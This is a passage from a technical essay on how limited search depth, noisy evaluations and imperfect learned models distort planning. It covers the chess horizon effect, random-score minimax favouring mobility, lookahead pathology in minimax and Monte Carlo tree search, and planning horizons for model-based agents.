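In one of his examples, White has a pawn close to promotion, a bishop and a knight. A three-ply search pushes the pawn at once. Black must give up a knight for it, so White gains a net 2 points but then has to force checkmate with only a bishop and a knight, which is notoriously difficult. White could instead have spent two moves bringing the bishop to a better square, which Black could not have prevented, and then promoted the pawn without letting Black trade the knight for it. The new queen appears only after the search has stopped, so the program doesn't choose this plan.

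Another example concerns an open file, a column without pawns along which a rook can attack. White can open the file at any time by exchanging pawns, but the best plan is to put a rook behind the pawn first. If White exchanges at once, a three-ply search ends with White's rook in sole control of the file, just before Black brings up a rook to contest it. If White moves the rook first, Black's reply falls within the three plies and the position scores lower, so the program opens the file too soon.

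In both examples the program passes up a sound detour. Its objective contains no discounting, so what may look like impatience is an effect of the short search. A search that is too short can therefore make a program miss good detours as well as take worthless ones.

The two effects aren't perfectly distinct. Berliner's examples of the positive effect also include one in which the gain is illusory. White wants a knight on a central square, but Black can drive it away with a pawn. A five-ply search finds a line that starts with two exchanges, which take up four plies, and moves the knight on the fifth. The search stops there, before Black's pawn move, so the program scores the manoeuvre as a success and makes exchanges that achieve nothing.

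### Searching on until the position is quiet

The usual first repair is quiescence search, which postpones scoring until no captures are pending. Suppose a one-ply search takes a defended rook with a queen. If the program counts pieces at that moment, it is 5 points ahead. With quiescence search it does the following:

1. It reaches the normal search depth and checks whether either side can capture something.
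2. It plays out the captures, and in some programs also checks, but ignores all other moves. Here it finds that the opponent can take the queen.
3. It lets either player stop capturing when a further capture would be a mistake. UC Irvine's *Which nodes to search?* (1997), a set of lecture notes, calls this a "pass".
4. It scores the quiet position that remains and passes that score back up the tree. Capturing the rook now comes out at 5 − 9 = −4, so the program rejects it.

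Quiescence search improves the leaf evaluation without deepening the main search, and it adds little computation because few moves are captures. But the program in Berliner's bishop example already had a quiescence search. It failed because the move that traps the bishop is a quiet pawn advance, which a search limited to captures does not include. *Darkness on the Horizon (1)* (Friedel, 2020) describes the move as not conspicuous enough for the program to examine.

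The option to pass can also hide a loss. Berliner and McConnell (1994), in *B\* Probability Based Search*, show a position in which a black pawn attacks two white pieces at once. It is White's turn and White has no good capture, so the program lets White pass and scores both pieces as safe, even though White can move only one of them away.

Berliner preferred to use the same rules for the main search and the quiescence search, so that the program would not miss a threat when moving from one to the other. This requires limiting the search without a fixed depth. His program, CAPS-II, often searched 10 plies when the best programs of the day searched 5, but it had other gaps in its chess knowledge and did not play a good complete game.

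### Extending the search along forcing lines

The other common fix is to search some lines more deeply than others. Hyatt, who co-wrote the chess program Cray Blitz, says that checks and captures are the most common delaying moves because the opponent usually has to respond to them. A program about to lose its queen can give check after check until the search reaches its limit. A check extension adds one ply to the search whenever a player gives check, and a recapture extension adds one when a player takes back after a capture.

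In the queen-and-rook example, suppose the program gives up its rook by capturing something and the opponent recaptures. One extra ply extends the six-ply search to seven, after which it is the opponent's turn. The quiescence search then finds the capture of the queen on the eighth ply. The program counts both losses, so it keeps its rook.

Each extension only partly offsets the delay, though, because a check and its reply take two plies and the extension gives back one. A program therefore needs six checks to use up a six-ply search, instead of three. If the extension gave back both plies, the search could follow a series of checks forever. UC Irvine's notes suggest counting each ply as 24 units and always extending by fewer than 24, which guarantees that every line eventually ends.

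Extensions also don't help with delays they weren't designed to detect. Marsland (1991), in *Computer Chess and Search*, gives an example, based on a study by Hermann Kaindl, in which a bishop attacks the program's queen from a distance. The program blocks the bishop with a pawn, the bishop takes it, and the program blocks it with another. After four pawns, an eight-ply search has reached its limit, and the program calculates that it has saved its queen at a loss of 4 points. If it searched two plies deeper, it would need a fifth delay to hide the loss of the queen. A deeper search makes the error rarer, because the sacrifices must together be worth less than the piece they seem to save, but four pawns are still worth much less than a queen.

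Even a 10-ply search could miss a threat that had only been postponed. Berliner and McConnell describe a game position in which Hitech, a chess machine built at Carnegie Mellon University, made a queen move that left one of its bishops in danger of being trapped. Its search found a rook move that postponed the need to rescue the bishop, so the position looked safe when the search stopped. A different version of Hitech, called B\*, worked out what each side could do with an extra move and then investigated those threats further. It searched some lines to a depth of 14 and found the attack on the bishop. Berliner and McConnell saw no horizon effects in B\* except in the short fixed-depth searches it used to estimate threats.

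Hyatt writes that the effect was very common in the 1970s, when programs searched 4 or 5 plies, and that it still exists but is much less obvious at modern depths. Some old repairs have become unnecessary. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20240209-1806* (2024) records that the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, removed its check extension after testing the change in two series of 52,288 and 44,958 games. The simpler version won slightly more games than it lost in both series, so the extension no longer made Stockfish stronger, but this doesn't prove that the program never falls for a delaying check.

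### Testing a detour with a deeper search

The program in the queen-and-rook example values a queen at 9 and a rook at 5 at every search depth. Search depth changes how much of the loss it counts. Someone who saw only the moves might conclude that the program cared about its queen above everything else. The sacrifice resembles an instrumental subgoal because it seems to protect something useful, but it doesn't help the program win or even keep its queen.

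Improving either the search or the leaf evaluation while keeping the objective fixed can expose such an error. In Berliner's bishop position, a three-ply search finds the pawn advance if its quiescence search also considers moves that attack trapped pieces. Giving up the central pawn then no longer seems to save the bishop. In the queen-and-rook example, searching two plies deeper exposes the error.

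Friedel describes a position in which Black can win by giving up a rook. Many programs of the early 1980s instead blocked White's bishop with four pawns, one after another. The bishop took them all, and the game became a draw. A modern engine won easily even when Friedel gave it only a thousandth of a second per move. But it differs from the old programs in both search and evaluation, so we can't tell from this comparison which improvement mattered.

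A planner still chooses a sound detour after both changes, just as it still fetches the tool in the first section's example when 10 steps remain. Berliner gives a chess example in which White sacrifices a queen and forces checkmate on the nineteenth ply. A five-ply search evaluates the sacrifice as a blunder, but once a search is deep enough to reach the checkmate, searching deeper cannot change the evaluation.

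A detour that appears as the search gets deeper is not necessarily useful. The rook sacrifice is absent at 4 plies, appears at 6 and disappears at 8. A program must search deep enough to find a threat before it can choose moves that delay the threat beyond its search horizon. Friedel exploited this against a commercial chess computer in 1983. The computer had a knight in the corner that it could not save, and it would have won by ignoring the knight. Instead of capturing the knight, Friedel moved his king one square away. The computer could then delay the loss beyond its horizon, so it gave away pawns to "save" the knight and only drew. According to Friedel, if the king had stayed close, the computer would have calculated that the knight was lost and won the game.

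A small increase in depth can also give a false result. Greenblatt's program at MIT and the one at Northwestern University included a version of this test. When either found a new best line, it searched that line two plies further to check that the advantage was still there. This catches the bishop error, because the threatened pawn advance comes on the next ply. Berliner points out that it can't reliably catch threats that take two or more moves to carry out. The extra search has to go beyond every delay available to the program, which can rarely determine in advance how far that is.

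## Chess search with random position scores

The programs in the previous section scored positions at bad moments, but their scores still measured the material on the board. In *Random Evaluations in Chess*, Beal and Smith (1994) used scores that measured nothing about the position. Their program searched ahead with ordinary minimax and gave each final position a random number as its score. At a search depth of one ply, this amounts to playing random moves. With deeper searches the program played much better, because searching through random scores favours positions where the program has many moves and its opponent has few. Such positions are useful in chess, but the program was not programmed to value them and had not inferred that they were useful.

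### Random scores against zeros

A program that searches five plies ahead finds every forced checkmate within that distance, because the rules of chess fix the score of a finished game. That alone would let it beat a player that chose legal moves at random. Beal and Smith therefore gave it an opponent that searched to the same depth and scored finished games by the same rules, but scored every unfinished position as zero. For most of the game, all of this opponent's moves tied at zero, so it picked one at random. Both programs could deliver and avoid the same checkmates, so any difference in their results had to come from the first program's random scores.

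They also ran two versions that gave the programs some chess knowledge. In one, both players counted material, and the random number was too small to outweigh the smallest difference in material. In the other, both players counted material only after a quiescence search had played out any captures. The opponent again had no random numbers at the leaves and used them only to choose between equally scored moves.

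*Temporal Difference Learning in Complex Domains* (Smith, 2000) reprints the paper with its game counts. The scores below are for the player with random numbers at the leaves, counting a draw as half a win.

| Search depth | Wins, losses and draws, random numbers only | Score, random numbers only | Score, with material | Score, with captures played out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 ply | 222, 239, 539 | 49.2% | 50.3% | 49.6% |
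| 2 plies | 389, 288, 323 | 55.1% | 56.1% | 60.4% |
| 3 plies | 331, 106, 563 | 61.3% | 55.7% | 85.5% |
| 4 plies | 953, 32, 15 | 96.1% | 82.2% | 81.3% |
| 5 plies | 200, 0, 0 | 100% | 63.7% | 97.0% |

Each score comes from 1,000 games, except at 5 plies, where the three versions played 200, 600 and 200. Beal and Smith stopped any game that reached 200 moves and awarded it to the side with more material. The rule can't explain the results, because fewer than 5 per cent of games at depths of 2 or more lasted that long, and in most of those the leader was at least five pawns ahead.

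The gain does not grow with every added ply. With material included, the score fell from 82.2 to 63.7 per cent between 4 and 5 plies. Beal and Smith attribute this to a known difference between odd and even depths, which is especially large when a search can stop halfway through an exchange. The version that played out captures had no such fall at 5 plies. The table compares only players searching to the same depth. Random scores beat zeros by more as both players search deeper, but the table does not show whether a five-ply player using random scores would beat a three-ply one.

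Beal and Smith stress that the random-score program is extremely weak compared with one that uses even very simple chess knowledge.

### Why random scores favour having more moves

Suppose White has two legal moves. Black has one legal reply to the first and two to the second. A two-ply search gives each of the three resulting positions a random score and assumes that Black will choose the reply with the lowest score. The first move is therefore worth its only score, and the second is worth the lower of its two.

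The lowest of the three scores is equally likely to belong to any of the three positions, and the move that leads to it is the one White rejects. The second move leads to two of the three positions, so White rejects it with probability 2/3 and plays the first move instead. If the two moves leave Black *q*₁ and *q*₂ replies, the same argument gives

P(White plays the first move) = *q*₂ / (*q*₁ + *q*₂)

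The formula holds for any independent random scores drawn from the same distribution, provided that exact ties do not occur. Multiplying every score by a thousandth would not affect it. The random term therefore still worked when Beal and Smith made it too small to outweigh any material, because even tiny noise at the leaves is enough to produce a systematic preference among moves that are otherwise equal.

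In a real chess position, the preference for restricting the opponent's replies can be very strong. Suppose White has 30 moves, one of which is a check that leaves Black 3 legal replies, while each of the others leaves 30. A player choosing moves at random gives the check one time in 30, while a two-ply search with random scores gives it about 68 per cent of the time. Even so, the search with random scores scored only 55.1 per cent at two plies, so restricting the opponent's next reply helps only a little by itself.

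At the third ply White moves again, and the search takes the highest score instead of the lowest. As with the gridworld rewards, the highest of *m* scores drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 averages *m*/(*m* + 1), so positions where White has more moves tend to get higher values. As the search goes deeper, these two tendencies alternate, raising the value of lines that leave White more moves and lowering the value of lines that leave Black more moves.

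Beal and Smith considered whether random numbers are just an inefficient way of counting moves. They thought this was partly true, but a program that counts legal moves at its leaves, as Shannon's formula does, measures mobility only where the search stops. Random scores reflect the choices available at every depth. In *An Answer*, a reply to a question from Hermann Kaindl, Beal (1994) suggested that in very deep searches random scores might even do better than counting moves at the horizon, but he had not tested this hypothesis.

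### The domination theorem

Mark Levene and Trevor Fenner, two computer scientists at the University of London, worked out when this preference is guaranteed. They called the method random minimaxing. Levene and Fenner (1995) showed that random minimaxing is stronger at two plies than at one if a move is better the more it restricts the opponent's replies. Their paper *The Effect of Mobility on Minimaxing of Game Trees* extended the analysis to any depth.

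One move dominates another if it leaves the opponent with no more choices, and the player with no fewer, at every later turn within the search. The domination is strict if the number of choices differs on at least one of those turns. Levene and Fenner prove that if one move strictly dominates another, random minimaxing is more likely to choose the dominating move. Their proof starts with two moves that differ at only one level of the tree, then changes further levels one at a time. They assume that all positions at the same depth after a given move have the same number of legal moves, which is only roughly true of real games. They also give finished games random scores, so no score in their model depends on who wins.

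Their example uses a three-ply search with two possible moves:

- Move *a* leaves the opponent 2 replies, and the player then has 3 moves after each.
- Move *b* leaves the opponent 3 replies, and the player then has 2 moves after each.

Moves *a* and *b* both lead to six final positions, but *a* strictly dominates *b* because it gives the opponent fewer choices and the player more.

Suppose each final position scores 1 or 2 with equal probability. After a given reply to move *a*, the player can reach a 2 unless all three final positions score 1, so the probability of being able to reach a 2 is 7/8. Move *a* is worth 2 only if the player can reach a 2 after both replies, which has probability (7/8)² = 49/64. The probability that move *b* is worth 2 is (3/4)³ = 27/64. Move *a* has the highest value, alone or tied, in 3691 of the 4096 ways to assign the scores, and move *b* does in 2283.

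These fractions add up to more than 1 because Levene and Fenner count a tie for both moves. The moves tie in 1878 cases, *a* is strictly better in 1813 and *b* in 405. With continuous scores, ties disappear and the search chooses *a* about 75 per cent of the time.

Coarse scores can almost entirely hide a difference in mobility. A post in *Questions for the Stockfish team*, a thread on a computer-chess forum, points out that if the only possible scores are 0 and 1, a position with 10 moves is about as likely to offer a 1 as a position with 100. With 10 moves, the chance is 99.9 per cent.

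Without domination, the theorem doesn't determine which move the search will prefer. Levene and Fenner change move *b* so that it leaves the opponent only 1 reply, still followed by 2 moves for the player. Move *b* then restricts the opponent more, while move *a* gives the player more choice later. With two possible scores, *a* is slightly more likely to have the highest value (211/256, against 207/256 for *b*). With three possible scores, *b* is more likely to have it (4802/6561, against 4562/6561 for *a*), and this remains true for any larger number of scores. With continuous scores, the search chooses *b* 55 per cent of the time. "Prefers mobility" is therefore only an approximate description of random minimaxing, because when restricting the opponent conflicts with giving the player more choice, the number of possible scores can determine which move is favoured.

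The theorem also compares moves at one fixed search depth. A move that dominates another over three plies may not do so over five, and Levene and Fenner show that searching deeper can make a good move less likely to be chosen. To prove that greater depth helps, they have to assume that the search goes at least two plies deeper and that, in the added part of the tree, good moves give the player much more choice and bad moves give the opponent much more choice.

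### When more moves mean a better position

The mathematics explains which moves the search prefers, but these moves help win a game only if positions in that game are usually better when the player has more choices and the opponent has fewer. Levene and Fenner call this the mobility assumption. They consider it reasonable for chess and for Othello, where restricting the opponent's choices is a well-known middle-game strategy.

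Long before the experiment, Slater (1950) counted legal moves in tournament games between chess masters in *Statistics for the Chess Computer and the Factor of Mobility*. In 78 games that one side had won by the 40th move, the eventual winners had more legal moves on average than the losers, and the gap widened as the games went on. But mobility was a weak predictor of individual results. Slater tried to sort games into wins, draws and losses from their positions at move 20, and scored the errors. Random sorting gave 89 error points per hundred games, compared with 63 for sorting by mobility and 55 for sorting by mobility and material together.

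Slater concluded that a computer might play tolerable chess by maximising the difference in mobility over a series of moves, once it had dealt with immediate tactics. MacDonald, Stumpers and Turing doubted this in *Discussion on Dr. E. Slater's Paper on Statistics for the Chess Computer*. Turing accepted that mobility was a useful sign of who was ahead in normal play, but denied that this made it wise to maximise mobility. He compared this to studying the laundry of successful men and deciding that the way to get ahead is to send a lot of shirts to the wash. Slater replied that an advantage in mobility usually appears several moves before any other sign of strategic advantage.

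That reply doesn't fully answer Turing, since well-placed pieces could produce both the early mobility and the later advantage. Beal and Smith's experiment is better evidence, because their program chose moves in a way that favours mobility and had no other strategic knowledge that could explain its success. If mobility were like the shirts, favouring it would not have helped the program win. But its opponents were choosing almost at random. Mobility may help little against a player who can set a trap, so Turing's warning could still hold for stronger play.

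Hyatt found the effect by accident in Crafty, a much stronger program with a skill setting that weakens it by mixing random numbers into its evaluation. In *Questions for the Stockfish team*, Hyatt, posting as bob, reported that even at the lowest setting Crafty's rating would not fall below about 1800, roughly the level of a good club player. Hyatt thought the effect had grown because programs now search far deeper than they could in 1994. This is weaker evidence than the original experiment. Another programmer in the thread, Daniel Shawul, objected that the scores still contained 1 per cent of Crafty's real evaluation. Crafty could also still find checkmates by search, an advantage that Beal and Smith deliberately gave to both sides.

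Beal expected the effect in nearly all games that people like to play, but thought Go would need separate treatment. In Go a player may place a stone on almost any empty point, so both sides have about the same number of moves, and that number falls steadily whoever is winning. Counting moves is therefore almost useless for judging who is ahead. Beal suggested adding captured stones to the random score and expected this to restore the benefit, but had not tried it.

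### When more options only look better

Even in chess, where the preference for positions with more moves is useful, the search calculates the wrong values. It may value a position with ten moves at 0.91 and a position with one move at 0.50, but the 0.91 is only the highest of ten random numbers. The same formula gives an agent's POWER when the numbers are real rewards and the agent collects the highest, but the scores in random minimaxing are not rewards.

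The same error affects any search with imprecise leaf scores, because taking the highest of several estimates tends to select one that is too high. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (2013) calls the underlying mistake, computing a function of estimates instead of estimating the function, "a cardinal sin of statistics". The exaggeration grows with the number of options. With normally distributed errors, the highest-scoring of 2 equally good options is overrated by 0.56 standard deviations on average, the highest-scoring of 10 by 1.54, and the highest-scoring of 30 by 2.04.

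Random errors in position scores can make an agent give up value to keep useless options open. Suppose one move leads to a single continuation worth 0.5, and another leads to ten continuations worth 0 each. The leaf evaluation is right on average, but each score is off by a random amount between −1 and +1. On average, the single continuation scores 0.5 and the highest-scoring of the ten scores 0.82. The agent therefore chooses the move with ten worthless continuations about 66 per cent of the time, and loses 0.5 each time it does. With only one worthless continuation, the agent would choose wrongly 28 per cent of the time.

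In most real searches, some of the spread among the scores is noise and some reflects true differences between the positions. If both parts are normally distributed, with variance τ² for the true differences and σ² for the noise, then the share of the apparent benefit from extra options that is real is

τ² / (τ² + σ²)

When the scores are exact, the share is 1 and the agent is right to value the choice in full. When half the variance is noise, having more options is worth only half as much as the search calculates. When all the variance is noise, the share is 0.

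One way to check for this error is to score the positions twice. The agent uses the first set of scores to pick the best continuation, then values that continuation by its score in the second set. The errors in the two sets are independent, so a lucky score in the first no longer raises the value. In the example with ten worthless continuations, the rate of wrong choices falls from 66 per cent back to 28 per cent. If the continuations really differ, the first set still helps the agent find the good ones, so positions with more options keep the real part of their advantage.

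If this correction were applied to both players' choices throughout Beal and Smith's program, it would remove the program's preference for mobility, because none of the scores contain any information. The program would probably also play worse, since mobility helps in chess even though the random scores give no reason to value it. In a game where the number of available moves had nothing to do with winning, the uncorrected program would favor mobility just as strongly, but this would not help it win.

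## Games and learned models in which deeper planning decides worse

In some games, a program with fairly good scores makes worse decisions the deeper it searches. The random-score program in the previous section, by contrast, played better at greater depths even though its scores meant nothing. Researchers call the harmful effect of depth lookahead pathology. Beal, who later ran the random-score experiment, and the computer scientist Dana Nau discovered it independently around 1980. It is broader than the horizon effect, which comes from particular threats that fall beyond the search depth, because it makes the average decision worse.

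Agents that plan with a learned model of their environment face a related problem, since small errors in the model build up over a long plan. Both problems matter for detours because the benefit of a detour usually comes late.

### How errors grow on the way up the tree

The early analyses used artificial games. In one by Judea Pearl, a random draw marks each square of a board as a win for one player or the other, so a player can't infer anything about a square from the ones next to it. The players take turns splitting the board and discarding part of it, and the last remaining square decides the winner.

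Suppose a program scores each position only as won or lost and is wrong 10 per cent of the time. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, work out what one ply of minimax does to such errors when the player has two moves:

- If both moves win, the program misjudges the position only if it misjudges both moves, which happens 1 per cent of the time.
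- If one move wins, the program must misjudge that move and judge the other correctly, which happens 9 per cent of the time.
- If both moves lose, a single mistake makes the position look won, and this happens 19 per cent of the time.

Scoring the position directly would give an error rate of 10 per cent, so the extra ply helps unless the position is lost.

Over several plies the harm can outweigh the help. Luštrek (2004), in *Minimax Pathology and Real-Number Minimax Model*, gives the equations. Let *k* be the share of positions that are lost for the player to move, *p* the chance that a lost position looks won, and *q* the chance that a won position looks lost. With two moves per position, the error rates one ply further up the tree are

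p′ = 1 − (1 − q)²

q′ = [2k(1 − k)p(1 − q) + k²p²] / (1 − (1 − k)²)

The divisor in the second equation is the share of won positions one ply further up.

A won position that looks lost can make the position above it, which is lost, look won. This error then spreads upwards in turn.

Suppose *k* = 0.38, a share that stays the same from ply to ply when each position has two moves, and leaf errors are 10 per cent. If one of the program's two moves wins and the other loses, it picks the losing move 10 per cent of the time after a one-ply search, 13 per cent after two plies, 18 per cent after four and 24 per cent after six. Luštrek shows that the error rate approaches 50 per cent as the search gets deeper, the same as choosing at random. Only a search that reaches the end of the game, where the rules give exact scores, avoids this.

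### Why most real games escape

Chess programs play better when they search deeper, so real games must differ from these artificial ones. *When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) examined several factors together in a large simulation study. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau summarise the results as showing that pathology is more likely and more severe when positions offer more moves, when the evaluation has fewer possible values, and when nearby positions are less alike.

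Luštrek (2008), in *Pathology in heuristic search*, explains how the number of moves per position interacts with the number of values the evaluation can take. Each ply of minimax keeps one of every *b* scores, where *b* is the number of moves, and tends to discard the very high and very low ones. If the evaluation starts with only a few values, soon only two are left, and the program again judges positions only as won or lost. This happens sooner with more moves per position.

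A single chess move seldom changes a position's value much, and this similarity between neighboring positions helps deeper search. Luštrek's 2004 model includes it by clustering the values of the positions one move later around the current position's value. With finely graded scores and random noise at the leaves, deeper searches in this model chose better moves for nearly all settings. To check the similarity assumption, Luštrek took 450,000 positions from a game played by the chess program Crafty and compared each one's score with the scores of the positions one move later. The differences clustered around zero, as in the model.

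In this kind of game, minimax can even reduce noise. Suppose two moves are truly worth 0 and 1, and each score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. The higher of the two scores averages 1.20, which is too high for the reason given in the previous section, but its standard deviation is only 0.87. If the program's other options are inflated by the same amount, the inflation cancels out and the program compares them more reliably. Zuckerman and colleagues cite a study of king-and-rook against king chess endgames in which deeper search made the scores less accurate but the decisions better. The inflation does not cancel out if one move leaves many more options than another, so noisy scores can then create a false preference for mobility.

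Real games have some pathology. In chess endgames, Nau and his co-authors found it in 5.5 to 9.2 per cent of positions, although deeper search was better overall. The figure was 19.7 per cent for the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle with no opponent. A modified version of the African board game Kalah showed pathology throughout the game when players had enough moves to choose from. Zuckerman and colleagues argue that any game both players can win must contain some pathological positions. They propose passing an error estimate up the tree with each score and stopping wherever further search would increase the estimated error. In Kalah, this method beat ordinary minimax when pathology was strong.

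Deeper search can also do worse for reasons other than errors growing up the tree. Luštrek found that mild pathology was common in path-finding on maps from commercial computer games. The agent searched *d* steps ahead and searched again only after taking *d* steps, so agents with shallower searches replanned more often, which partly explained their advantage.

### Monte Carlo search with perfect scores

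In all these minimax examples the leaf scores contain errors. Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022), in *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, show that MCTS can suffer from pathology even when every score is exact. They study the most widely used version, called UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees). At each position, UCT follows the move *a* with the highest value of

Q(a) + c · √(log n / n(a))

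Q(*a*) is the average result of move *a* so far, *n* is the number of visits to the current position, and *n*(*a*) is the number of visits to the position after the move. The constant *c* sets how strongly the search favours moves it has rarely tried. Unlike MuZero's formula, this one has no prior guess about which moves are good. When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the highest average.

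Nguyen and Ramanujan test UCT on artificial games that they build from the top down. Every position is a win for one of the two players. If the player to move is in a losing position, every move leads to another losing position for that player. If the player to move is winning, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each other move loses it with probability *r*, the critical rate. At *r* = 0 nobody can make a mistake, and at *r* = 1 each winning position has only one correct move.

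Suppose *r* = 1 and every position has two moves. The program is winning and must choose between the move that keeps the win and the one that loses. The table shows what share of the positions below each move are wins for the program.

| Plies below the move | Wins after the right move | Wins after the wrong move |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0% |
| 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 2 | 50% | 25% |
| 3 | 75% | 62.5% |
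| 4 | 37.5% | 31.3% |
| 6 | 34.4% | 32.8% |

The gap halves with every ply. In general, each ply multiplies it by 1 − *r*(1 − 1/*b*), so it shrinks faster when mistakes are more damaging or more moves are available.

With perfect scores, one-ply lookahead and minimax at any depth always choose correctly. But UCT averages the scores of all the positions it visits, including many that sensible players would never reach. If it explores every branch equally through ten full levels, it visits 1,023 positions below each move, and the right move leads to only ten more wins than the wrong one. In a larger tree, chance differences in which positions the search has visited on its last, unfinished level can easily outweigh such a small lead.

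The theorem states that at *r* = 1, UCT with a budget of *N* positions will show pathology if

c ≥ √(N³ / (2 log N))

This guarantees that UCT explores all branches equally, whatever results it finds. The condition requires an extreme value of *c*, at least 330 for a search of 100 positions and about 233,000 for 10,000 positions, whereas a common choice for scores between 0 and 1 is √2. The theorem therefore proves that perfect scores aren't always enough, but it is little evidence about how sensibly tuned programs behave. It is also compatible with an older result that UCT finds the best move if it can search forever, since real programs have to stop.

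The experiments are better evidence about practical settings. Nguyen and Ramanujan generated 500 games for each combination of settings and ran UCT with budgets from 10 to 100,000 positions. They gave it imperfect scores that imitated those of the chess program Stockfish. At *r* = 1, more search eventually made decisions worse for every value of *c* and every number of moves they tried. At *r* = 0.9 this happened mainly with many moves and large values of *c*, and at *r* = 0.5 it almost disappeared. In some games UCT decided well with about 100 positions and worse with 10,000. The scores were finely graded, so fine grading does not always prevent pathology. Minimax showed the same pathology, especially at critical rates of 0.7 and above. UCT showed almost none in Pearl's older games, though memory limits kept those games small.

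Nguyen and Ramanujan measured critical rates in chess to see whether real games resemble their model. They collected about 20,000 positions for each of several conditions, some from random play and some from strong play. Stockfish searched each position to 20 plies to decide who was winning, then searched the positions after each move to 19 plies. The critical rate was the share of alternative moves that changed the winner. This rate was above 0.9 in about 40 to 50 per cent of positions. At 36 plies into the game, most positions had a rate either below 0.1 or above 0.9.

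This measurement probably makes chess look more unforgiving than it is. The model has no draws, so the method counts a position as won even if Stockfish's evaluation gives only a tiny advantage. Early in a game, a slightly inferior move can turn a tiny advantage into a tiny disadvantage and count as a fatal mistake. Nguyen and Ramanujan also do not show that UCT plays chess worse when it searches longer, and they leave pathology in real applications to future work. They recommend that users plot performance against search effort before relying on more search.

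These games contain no detours, but they give another reason to doubt a detour that appears only when a program gets more computation. The extra computation may have made the averages less informative.

### The best horizon for an imperfect model

Chess and Go programs have the rules of their game built in, but a robot or video-game agent often has to learn from experience what its actions do, and then plans with a model that is only partly right. Jiang and colleagues (2015) proved a bound on how much such an agent loses by planning as if its model were correct. *POMRL* and *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* both restate this bound.

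The agent's performance is judged with a discount factor γ₀, which belongs to its objective, but it may plan with a smaller one, γ. For rewards between 0 and 1, its loss compared with perfect planning is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

(γ₀ − γ) / ((1 − γ₀)(1 − γ)) + (2γ / (1 − γ)²) · u

where u = √(log(2SA|Π| / δ) / (2m))

Here *m* is the number of times the agent has tried each action in each state, *S* and *A* are the numbers of states and actions, and |Π| is the number of policies that could be optimal at γ. The quantity *u* measures uncertainty about the model and shrinks as the agent gathers data.

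The formula is easier to read in terms of effective horizons. Let H = 1/(1 − γ) and H₀ = 1/(1 − γ₀). The bound is then

(H₀ − H) + 2H(H − 1) · u

The part in the first brackets is the loss from ignoring the distant future, and it falls by one unit for each step added to the horizon. The remaining part is the loss from using a wrong model. It grows roughly with the square of the horizon because errors accumulate as the agent bases each prediction on the slightly wrong state it predicted before.

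If *u* is held fixed, the sum is smallest when H is about 1/(4u) + 1/2. At *u* = 0.02, that is 13 steps. Halving *u* takes four times as much data and raises the best horizon to 25.5 steps. (In fact, *u* also rises slowly with γ, because more policies could be optimal at a higher γ.) The best planning horizon therefore grows as the model becomes more accurate, up to the horizon of the agent's actual objective.

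The bound is nearly useless as a guarantee. With γ₀ = 0.99 an agent can earn at most 100 units, and at *u* = 0.02 the bound guarantees only that the agent will lose no more than about 93 of them. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* calculated the bound for small random environments with ten states and two actions. It recommended planning with the full horizon only when the agent had more than 900,000 samples of each transition.

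The predicted pattern is much more robust than the numbers. When agents in the same random environments learned their models from 5, 10, 20 or 50 trajectories of ten steps each, intermediate values of γ worked best, and the best value rose with the amount of data. *POMRL* found that longer horizons also became worthwhile, with the same number of samples, when the model included accurate prior knowledge, which an agent might gain from related tasks.

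A shorter horizon works here because it limits how a plan can exploit errors in the model. *Mitigating Planner Overfitting* obtained almost the same curve without shortening the horizon, by making the agent plan as if some of its actions would be random. A plan that succeeds only if the model is right about every detail looks much worse under that assumption. A moderate amount of randomness was again best, and agents with more data needed less.

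### What happens when a trained agent looks further ahead

The bound concerns discounting, but the same trade-off appears when researchers change search depth directly. *HaM-World* (2026) describes an agent for simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart or making a two-legged "cheetah" run. The agent samples 128 candidate action sequences, predicts their results with its learned model, and improves the best ones over six rounds. It scores each sequence by adding the predicted reward to a learned value for the final state. Like MuZero, it replans at every step.

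The system normally searches 6 steps ahead. To test whether searching further would help, the researchers changed only the search depth and did not retrain the model.

| Task | Return at 6 steps | Best depth and return | Return at 20 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cartpole | 58.9 | 12 steps, 63.6 | 61.7 |
| Cheetah | 184.4 | 14 steps, 196.2 | 168.1 |
| Finger | 254.0 | 6 steps, 254.0 | 36.0 |
| Reacher | 150.6 | 6 steps, 150.6 | 126.0 |

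The best depth was between 6 and 14 steps on every task. The agent did worse at 20 steps than at 6 on three of the four tasks, and planning took more than three times as long. On Finger, where a robotic finger has to spin an object, the agent's return fell by 86 per cent.

The objective stayed the same, so these losses are planning errors. But the model's predictions may not be the only cause. A 20-step plan contains more than three times as many actions as a 6-step plan, and the agent sampled only 128 candidates for either, so it searched the possible 20-step plans less thoroughly. It had also gathered its training data while planning 6 steps ahead, which may favour that setting. Prediction error alone does not explain the pattern, because on Cartpole it was more than nine times as large at 20 steps as at 3, yet the agent did slightly better with the longer search.

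The decision depends on whether the model ranks the candidate plans correctly. *HaM-World* tested this by giving its model and that of an earlier agent, TD-MPC2, the same 64 action sequences in 600 situations, then running the sequences in the simulator to see which was best. Its own model ranked the best sequence first 33 per cent of the time, against 15 per cent for TD-MPC2's. Even the better model usually failed to identify the best plan, although the plans it ranked highest were often reasonably good.

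A model that predicts the next moment well may still work poorly for distant goals. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, rebuilt a published world model for a simple task in which an agent moves around two rooms joined by a door. With the original model, the agent reached 84 per cent of goals 25 video frames ahead but only 14 per cent of those 100 frames ahead, even with three times as many steps to get there. Singh then compared three trained versions whose one-step prediction errors differed by a factor of seven. The more accurate versions did better on near goals, but the least accurate was by far the best on distant ones, where the other two ended up farther from the goal than an agent acting at random.

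Singh's results show that one-step accuracy can be misleading, but they don't show that this model is especially bad at detours, such as when an agent may first have to move away from its goal to reach a door to the other room. After matching for distance, Singh first found an advantage of 39 percentage points for goals in the same room. The advantage fell to 13 points when the scaling of the actions changed, and it became a disadvantage of 6 points with another trained version. All the results come from one task and one training seed per model.

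### Long tasks with short imagined plans

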